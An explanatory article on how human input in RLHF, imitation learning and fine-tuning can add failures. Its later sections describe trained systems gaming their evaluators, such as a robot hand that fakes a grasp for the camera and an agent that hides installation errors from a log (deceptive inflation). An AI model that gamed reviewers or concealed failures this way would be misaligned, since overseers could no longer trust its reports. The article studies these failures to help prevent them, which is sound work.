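# When human involvement in training adds failures instead of removing them

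## What does it mean for human involvement to add a failure?

In human-in-the-loop training, people shape a machine-learning system while it learns. They show it what to do, judge what it produces, or step in when it goes wrong. Developers trained ChatGPT and Claude this way, and robotics researchers use the method too. Developers use it mostly because they can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot write it as a formula. But the people involved make mistakes, and training can turn a mistake into behaviour the system would not otherwise have had.

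Researchers call the system under training a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or answer in each situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions or answers that earned more. Traditionally, a programmer supplied the reward by writing a function to calculate it.

### A boat race and a backflip

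OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average scored 20 percent more than human players.

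DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to faulty reward shaping. Designers often reward a learner for intermediate steps so that it gets feedback before the final outcome. Here those rewards changed the optimal policy, so going in circles was the best solution to the problem as written. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the training reward without doing what the designers wanted. A better learning algorithm would probably just have found the lagoon sooner.

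OpenAI suggested several remedies, including demonstrations, human evaluation of the agent's attempts, and shared control of the boat. Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described using human evaluation to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned a reward from those choices, RL trained the robot on that reward, and the person then compared new clips. After about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

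OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied backward rotation by a weighted sum of height and velocity terms, and the robot trained on it flipped too, though less elegantly. The comparison is informal, since the researchers themselves did the judging in the backflip run and also judged which flip was more elegant, based on two videos.

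### How people reach the policy

People contribute to training in four ways. The first is demonstration, in which a person does the task and the policy learns to copy them. For language models this usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model already trained on a large body of text learns to imitate chosen example answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that stronger models now write most of those examples, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Some tasks are also hard for anyone to demonstrate, such as how a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body should move.

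Annotator feedback comes from people hired to judge outputs, usually on prompts they did not write. They may score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, but developers more often ask them which of two outputs is better, which is called a preference comparison. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people made them much more consistently than they gave absolute scores. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though AI-generated comparisons perform about as well in academic work.

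User feedback comes from people using the system for their own purposes. They give it by clicking a thumbs-up, choosing between two answers, or picking one of several generated images. Some companies train on these signals, and others use them only to compare models. Unlike most annotators, users wrote the prompt and have a stake in the answer.

A correction is input that a person gives while the system is acting. The person may take over the controls, relabel an action, push a robot's arm aside or stop the machine. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that corrections take a fair amount of effort and depend on the skill of the person giving them.

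### RLHF step by step

Much of the evidence about language models concerns one procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to score highly on a reward model learned from human judgements. Lambert takes as canonical the version that OpenAI published in 2022 for its model InstructGPT:

1. SFT on roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them by human writers, turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions.
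2. The model produces competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and annotators say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences.
3. The model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical description of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a single number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

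P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons, which pushes the reward of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. The reward predicts approval, and nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is true or safe.

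In the RL stage the policy does not maximise reward alone. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Casper and colleagues report that without a penalty on this divergence, language models trained with RL often end up producing nonsensical text.

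The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^(d/β). With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148. Real training falls short of this ideal, but small differences in reward can still grow into large differences in behaviour. β is a main control on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes a policy toward high-scoring outputs.

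### The same training without the human

An added failure is one that occurs, or occurs more often, because of the human input. The size of the effect is the probability of the failure under the policy trained with the human input, minus its probability under a policy trained the same way without it.

Whether human involvement added a failure depends on what we compare it with. If we compare a model before and after a round of RLHF, we attribute every change to the annotators, including faults of the optimiser. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, and that RL narrows the range of a model's answers. A more precise test keeps the algorithm the same and changes only the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes such a test in theory. One reward model would be fitted to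 comparisons that contain a given human bias and another to comparisons without it, and a policy would be trained on each from the same starting point with the same penalty. Any difference between the ideal policies would then come from the bias.

Christiano and colleagues ran something close to it on Atari games, training some agents on human comparisons and others on comparisons generated automatically from the true game score. In Qbert, the agent trained on automatic labels eventually came near the level of ordinary RL. The agent trained on human labels failed to learn to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Human involvement added a failure here, though a harmless one, and the result rests on a single run with human labels. In Enduro, a driving game, human input helped. An agent exploring at random seldom passes another car, so it learned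 little from the game score. Annotators rewarded any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent drove better than one trained with the standard RL algorithm.

A person who merely fails to catch an error has not added a failure. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time. If the summariser would have made those errors anyway, the evaluators added no failures. They would add failures if training on their ratings made such errors more common, for example because fluent summaries with hidden mistakes scored higher than plainer correct ones.

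A fault also doesn't count as added if it was already in the data. A model trained on web text picks up the prejudices in that text, and they can persist through RLHF. Sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy, also occurs in models that no annotator has rated, so its presence in a finished chatbot is not by itself evidence that annotators caused it. An increase would be evidence if other causes could be ruled out, but that is often hard. ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and OpenAI had selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers, yet Casper and colleagues still call the exact cause unclear.

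### Random, systematic and learner-dependent error

Random errors, such as misreading a clip or pressing the wrong key, can favor either option. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10 percent chance that any human answer is a coin toss. Suppose that 80 percent of careful judges would prefer A to B. With a tenth of the answers random, the expected share falls to 77 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). The measured gap narrows, but A still wins. Sampling noise adds further error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, from about 4 percentage points with 100 labels to 0.4 with 10,000.

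Reward models tolerate a good deal of label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25 percent of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, where guessing scores 0.5, and remained competitive with a model trained on clean labels. With 50 percent randomised, it scored 0.757. The score fell to near chance, 0.532, only when every label was random.

Systematic error leans the same way each time, so more labels do not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a fraction f of the labels come from people whose judgement leans by δ towards some kind of answer, the average preference moves from p to p + fδ, however many labels there are. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. Noise would hide this shift in a hundred labels, but with ten thousand the reward model would learn the wrong value more precisely. The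 shift is worth about 0.12 in reward, so at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^1.2, or 3.3. These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with bias from annotators working under sustained stress, and they have no data yet to show that it occurs.

When annotators share errors, a large workforce is also less informative than it looks. In the same paper's example, annotators work in clusters of 200, and their judgements within a cluster correlate at 0.1. A thousand of these annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured the real correlation among RLHF annotators.

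A systematic error can favour different sides on different questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a bias towards whatever stance the user has signalled, so its direction changes with the prompt. A systematic error can also look like random carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied annotators who gave conflicting harm ratings to similar prompts. In one dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether removing those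 annotators gives a better reward model. But averaging over all the annotators would not have cancelled the effect of the inconsistency, because the less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings.

Learner-dependent error changes with the policy's behavior, because annotators judge some outputs well and others badly, and training changes which outputs they see. Suppose one answer in a hundred from the starting policy is convincing but wrong, and annotators overvalue such answers enough to give them a lead of 0.5 in reward over other answers. An audit at the start would find a problem with 1 percent of answers. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by 148, from 1:99 to about 3:2. The annotators are then wrong about 60 percent of the answers they see, even though their judgement has not changed. OpenAI reported a similar case in which a simulated robot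 hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

More labels on the old outputs cannot fix this, because the policy now produces outputs that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels came automatically from the game score, so human error did not cause this. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. However, new labels help only where the person can see what is wrong with the new outputs. Otherwise, as Casper and colleagues describe, features with overestimated rewards become steadily more common in the data and features with underestimated rewards disappear, until the policy no longer produces the alternatives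 that a person would need to see to correct it.

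## What goes wrong when a machine copies what people do?

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. A driving policy, for example, learns to predict steering angles from camera images. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does much the same with language, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word.

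Copying differs from ordinary prediction because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. The way a policy steers a car largely determines what its camera records a second later, whereas a program that labels photographs has no effect on which photograph comes next.

### Compounding error

Suppose a driving policy trained to copy a human drifts a little towards the kerb. The human never drove there, so the recordings contain no example of steering back. The policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes the car somewhere even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives it as the reason a policy with a very small training error can still perform badly.

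In the worst case, a policy never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. If it makes that first mistake with probability ε at each step of a task H steps long, the expected number of wrong steps is about εH²/2 when εH is small, compared with εH for a policy that recovers at once. With ε at 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the policy that never recovers gets about 5 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 for the one that recovers at once. In a task of 200 steps, the policy that never recovers gets about 19 wrong.

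*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of H, the length of the task, even if it can ask the expert for more labels during training. The error often grows more slowly in real tasks, and a standard remedy is to have a person label the situations the learner actually reaches. But according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, and longer demonstrations do not help.

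A policy that copied a flawless computer program would still suffer from compounding error, so I would not count this as a failure that human involvement adds. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the policy visits bad situations during training and earns low rewards there. Compounding error does, however, make the flaws that come from demonstrations more harmful.

### Copying what people get wrong

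A policy that predicts what people do will also predict their mistakes. The best-known test of this for language models is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, while people were truthful on 94 percent.

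The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks. Lin and colleagues expected this if the false answers came from the training text, since a model that imitates text better also reproduces popular myths more faithfully. They concluded that making models bigger was a less promising way to make them truthful than training them to do something other than imitate web text.

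The test has become less reliable since those results. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that it has leaked into training data. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier using six surface features could separate TruthfulQA's correct answers from its incorrect ones with substantial accuracy. A high score today may therefore reflect memorization or surface features of the answers.

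Low scores on TruthfulQA are still informative, and small models still get them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on a multiple-choice form of the test. A version with only SFT on crowd-sourced answers scored 54.4, and the developer's fully trained version scored 58.2. These figures are not comparable with the 58 percent from 2021, which was for answers the models wrote themselves, but they suggest that a much longer training process raised this small model's score only slightly.

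Whether people added these falsehoods depends on the stage of training. The misconceptions in pretraining text came from people, but there is no large body of language that people did not write or shape, so the realistic alternative is human text with the known myths filtered out. Annotators who write example answers for SFT add a myth only if their answers make the model repeat it more often.

### Copying the wrong cause

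A policy can learn the wrong lesson even when the demonstrator does everything right. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard information drives well on the road.

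The brake light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it is also an excellent predictor of it. If the driver brakes for 30 frames in a row, a policy that brakes whenever the light is on misses only the first. That rule is also much easier to learn than recognising a pedestrian. Once the policy is driving, though, the light comes on only after the policy itself has braked, so the policy never starts braking. This is causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for the reason behind it.

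De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one set of policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. With the same demonstrations and networks, these policies needed many more examples to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. The usual check, testing predictions on recordings held back from training, would therefore have favoured the wrong policy.

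Wang and colleagues tested driving policies in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

The remedy was to test which inputs mattered. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, too many to try them all, so they ran the network on a sample of subsets, recorded the total reward of each run and fitted a simple model of how much each input helped. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. It also restored the lost performance in two of the three Atari games. Asking the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagreed helped on the control tasks but not on Atari.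 The method also needs inputs that separate one factor from another, which raw camera images do not do.

Researchers still disagree about what to call the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite work that rejects causal confusion as the explanation and instead points to the way a policy's own actions change the situations it faces. They think the hazard remains under either name, since each known case has needed its own fix, and I think they are right. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a misleading cue does no harm until the policy's own behaviour breaks the link between the cue and the correct action.

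Guo and colleagues leave a large robot policy unchanged and train a small network to correct it, using the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's own. If the small network receives the large policy's planned action as input, it can cancel that action, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few examples. They removed that input, and with two hours of human data the robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

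Humans did not cause the causal confusion in de Haan and colleagues' own tests, where the demonstrations were synthetic. Reinforcement learning would be the natural alternative there, since a policy that waits for the brake light would earn a poor reward, and the most successful remedy used reward in this way. The model matters too, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that robot policies built on different pretrained models differed substantially in how much they relied on shortcuts, even with the same dataset.

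People contribute to the problem when their habits create a misleading pattern in the training data. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot had to pack a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. The resulting policies inferred their progress from how the table looked, without keeping track of what they had already packed. If the operator had varied the starting layout and the packing order, the table's appearance would have been a less reliable guide to progress.

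### Copying someone who knows more

The brake light gave the policy information that the driver did not need. A subtler problem arises in the reverse case, when the demonstrator knows something the policy cannot see. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and opens the right box every time. A policy learns from recordings of which box the expert chose and what was in it, but is not told where the prize is.

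In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The policy therefore picks a box at random, which is reasonable. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in its data, but the true chance is one half. The policy wrongly treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was.

The error is visible in the formula for updating on what has happened. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. After watching an expert, the correct rule is

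P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term is what the expert's choice reveals about θ. If the policy chose the action itself, without knowing θ, that term should go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that someone imposes from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes.

Ortega and colleagues showed the consequences in a simulated game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a policy that makes the error starts by picking machine 3. It counts its own choice as evidence, which multiplies its odds that machine 3 is the best by six (60 percent divided by 10). If the machine then pays nothing, the policy divides those odds by only three, because the other machines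 fail to pay 75 percent of the time and the best one 25 percent. The probability it gives to machine 3 therefore rises from 20 percent to 33 after a loss, whereas under the correct rule it would fall to about 8.

The policy settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with the error. In one run with the error, it played a wrong machine in all 20 rounds and won 5 times. In all three runs with the correct rule, it was playing the best machine almost every time by the end.

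A language model is in a similar position because it learns from text by people whose knowledge and intentions it cannot observe. If it writes a false statement, it may then continue as though a well-informed person had written it. More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve this, since they never show what the expert would have done after the learner's own choice. Ortega and colleagues propose that an expert supply the right action at each point the learner reaches. They also say the problem is negligible when the learner's observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

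The demonstrator here need not be human either. Any teacher with private information would do, including a stronger AI model.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

SFT creates this gap in practice. An annotator writes an answer that contains a fact, and the model learns to produce the answer whether or not it learned the fact in pretraining. Several researchers suspected that this would teach models to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods fluently. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and simple questions about people, places and works.

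Researchers first asked a model each question many times, using ten different prompts, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on separate test questions was 37.5 percent if they stopped training at the best point, but 25.8 percent if they continued until the model had memorised everything. The extra training also lowered accuracy on test facts that the original model had reliably known, from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. When the model had half known the training facts, the extra training lowered overall accuracy only from 43.6 to 43.2 percent.

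The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so the harm came late in training and stopping early avoided most of it. Gekhman and colleagues also took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know." Before the change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0 percent right. Afterward, it answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to 36 percent and wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent.

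Fine-tuning may encourage hallucinations because new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in smaller open models, where accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, using realistic names, such as Bergadena, for some places and random codes for others. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. A general habit of guessing, learned because the model always had to answer in training, should have done similar harm in both cases, so the results fit interference between facts better.

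A penalty for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF, cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

But Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model used to answer correctly. The evidence for guessing is better on questions it could never answer, which they do not measure. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of the same crowd-sourced answers. All three had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but they differed in how many of the factual claims the model could already recall. Asked for 500 biographies, the version trained only on known claims declined 214 times, the version with half known claims declined 13 times, and the version with none declined 4 times. In the biographies they did write, the share of supported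 claims was 51.8, 39.5 and 39.1 percent, respectively. The number of claims per answer also varied somewhat, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, it looks as though a model can learn from refusals where its knowledge ends, and that training it on answers beyond its knowledge undoes this.

In the main experiment, Becker and colleagues removed about a fifth of the factual claims from the training answers, and the share of supported claims in the model's biographies rose from 36.0 to 56.2 percent. But the more cautious model declined about half of the biography requests, and the total number of supported claims fell by half.

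Compared with SFT on answers that stay within the model's knowledge, SFT on the annotators' answers does add this failure. It can also happen without human annotators. Gekhman and colleagues took their facts from a database, and a stronger model writing the answers would create the same gap. Having the model write its own training answers doesn't solve the problem either. When Becker and colleagues tried this, the supported share in biographies was 34.0 percent, slightly lower than with the crowd's answers, presumably because the model was now training on its own errors. Human answers with the unknown claims removed worked better.

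### Mixing skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Demonstrators also differ from one another. If one operator moves a robot arm to the left of an obstacle and another moves it to the right, a policy that averages the two paths will hit the obstacle. Operators differ in skill as well as style, so a policy that copies all of them will copy mistakes such as missed grasps.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of demonstrators' skill in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced people each gave 50 demonstrations by remote control. The table gives success rates on a simulated task in which the robot picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. Plain cloning uses only the current situation, while cloning with memory also uses what came before.

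| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 experienced + 100 inexperienced | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 experienced + 100 adequate | 56.7% | 74.0% |

This is the clearest case of human input adding a failure, at least compared with better human input. With the same task, algorithm and number of demonstrations, the policy with memory did 27 percentage points worse when trained on demonstrations from inexperienced operators instead of experienced ones. But adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experts' made plain cloning worse and cloning with memory better.

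I suspect that memory can both help and hurt a policy, although its benefit seems to contradict the driving results, in which a policy did worse when it could see its recent path. People act partly on what they have just done, so the past helps to predict their actions, but it also offers shortcuts. Mandlekar and colleagues saw signs of this harm too. Policies that worked from exact object positions did much worse when they were also given the speed of the robot's hand or the positions of its joints.

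Without people, the robot would have had little to copy. Mandlekar and colleagues also collected demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent, but it could solve only the two easiest tasks, even after substantial tuning. On those two, policies that copied the agent did worse than policies that copied people. Among policies with memory, those trained on the agent's data placed a can in a bin 68.7 percent of the time, against 100 percent for those trained on human data. The comparison is not fair, because the agent's data deliberately included attempts from early in its training. On harder tasks, which the agent could not solve, policies trained on one skilled operator's demonstrations placed a nut 84.0 percent of the time and passed a hammer between two robot arms 71.3 percent of the time.

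More recent work tries to discard only the worst of the human data. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that judge a demonstration by its own properties from methods that judge it by its usefulness to the policy. *Learning from the Best* (2026) takes the first approach, scoring how smooth the movement is with a measure from rehabilitation medicine. On the hammer task, it reports a 16 percent higher success rate with 50 of the 300 demonstrations. On a real robot pushing a block, a related measure gave a 20 percent improvement with half the data.

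*Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead estimates how much each recorded action affects the policy's predictions on a set of held-back examples. This method beat filters based on the similarity of situations and actions by up to 23.2 percent in simulation and 30.0 percent on real robots. *CUPID* (2025) uses a similar technique and can also remove demonstrations that contain a misleading correlation, so it partly remedies causal confusion. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) extends the testing to people who may one day teach robots at home, including an older adult who steered a robot arm to open a microwave.

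The gains are large, though several are best cases. My main doubt is that a filter that keeps only the smoothest recordings could remove examples of recovering from mistakes. Clumsy demonstrations often include these, and a policy needs them once compounding error has taken it off course. A filter would also have to take account of the learner, since the inexperienced operators' demonstrations helped one of Mandlekar and colleagues' learners and hurt the other.

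## Can a system learn to look right instead of being right?

People can often judge whether a task was done well even if they could not do it themselves, which is much of the appeal of training on their ratings. But a rating depends on what the person can see. If a bad result looks the same as a good one, it earns the same reward, and training will produce more of whichever is easier to achieve.

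### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known case is a simulated robot hand from the same project as the backflips. People again compared short clips of the robot's attempts. OpenAI reported that instead of grasping the object, the hand learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

The evaluators misjudged depth. In a flat image, a hand hovering in front of a ball can cover almost the same area as a hand closed around it. Evaluators who took the hovering hand for a grasp preferred those clips, so training made the hand hover more often. Hovering was probably also easier to discover than a real grasp, which requires the fingers to close in the right place at the right moment. The policy could learn to hover just by repeating the movements that scored well, without any representation of the evaluators or their beliefs.

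The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The fix depended on somebody noticing the false grasp, which is fairly easy in a simulator, where the position of every object is recorded, and harder elsewhere. The case shows that this failure can happen, but OpenAI gave no figures for how often the hand did it.

Human involvement added this failure if the alternative is a reward calculated from the simulator's record of the hand and the object, because that record shows whether the hand is grasping the object or only hovering. But a hand-written reward might have had other loopholes, as the one in the boat race did.

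### Training on appearances

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general case where evaluators see only part of what a policy does. In their model, the policy passes through a sequence of states s, and the true return G(s) is the total reward for that whole sequence, by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a camera image or a log file. People who rate ChatGPT's answers, for example, do not see every web page it read.

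From the observation, the evaluator forms a belief about what may have happened. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they give to the sequence s′ after seeing O(s), and they judge by the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over all possible sequences s′. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant. RL then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over what the policy does, but the designers wanted to maximise J, the average of G.

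The evaluator can think too well or too badly of what happened:

Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, which means that it performs worse in order to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps, but the student spends the whole hour on it, which keeps the adviser better informed but harms the project.

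Neither definition refers to intention, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without aiming to deceive, as long as it causes false beliefs and scores better as a result.

The main theorem compares two policies. Let π* be truly optimal but not optimal in appearance, and let π_obs be optimal in appearance but not truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof is short. For any policy,

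J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

because the apparent return of each sequence exceeds its true return by E⁺ or falls short of it by E⁻. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if the average overestimation error rises or the average underestimation error falls. A rise in overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

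The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that RL finds the best policy for the reward it is given. It also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, who chooses between observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues think this is optimistic, since real people have other weaknesses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people failed to notice 91 percent of the preferences that the experimenter secretly swapped, so even the assumption of stable preferences is doubtful. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But it puts no lower limit on the harm, which could be trivial.

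Another assumption is that the evaluator's belief stays fixed as the policy changes. If the evaluator knew exactly which policy produced the observation and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. Someone who knew that the robot hand nearly always hovered would not mistake the picture for a grasp. Evaluators usually know much less than this about a policy that is still changing, so learner-dependent error is hard to avoid here.

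### A hidden error message

Suppose a policy has to install some software, and a human evaluator judges it by the log. Success is worth 1 and failure −1. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds and an error message when it fails, but the policy can add a short command that hides errors. If the log shows no error, the evaluator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the installation succeeded. Hiding a failure therefore raises its score from −1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

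With a gap of 1.6, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the evaluator will prefer the hidden failure 83 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, ideal RLHF would multiply the odds of hiding the failure rather than showing it by e^16, or about nine million.

A third option is a detailed log that reports everything, including errors. After a success, reading the log wastes time, which lowers the value of the result by 0.2 to 0.8, and the evaluator sees this. The table gives the average values when the installation usually works and when it works half the time.

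| Logging | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% success | True value, 95% success | Apparent value, 95% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Errors hidden | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Detailed | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the installation works half the time, training favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. When it works 95 percent of the time, training favours the detailed log, which is overjustification, because the policy gives up 0.19 of true value to prove successes that the evaluator would otherwise have doubted. The evaluator has the same beliefs in both cases. (Hiding errors has the same true value as normal logging in this table. The theorem strictly applies only if hiding costs something, for instance because the user discovers the failure later.)

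A more suspicious evaluator is only a partial remedy. In Lang and colleagues' own version, the policy first installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. A log that does not mention CUDA could mean that the policy hid a failure or never tried. An open failure lowers the reward by 5, and a hidden one lowers it by a further r because the user dislikes concealment. If the installation is worth attempting, RLHF teaches the policy to hide errors whenever the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), which is one half when r is 5.

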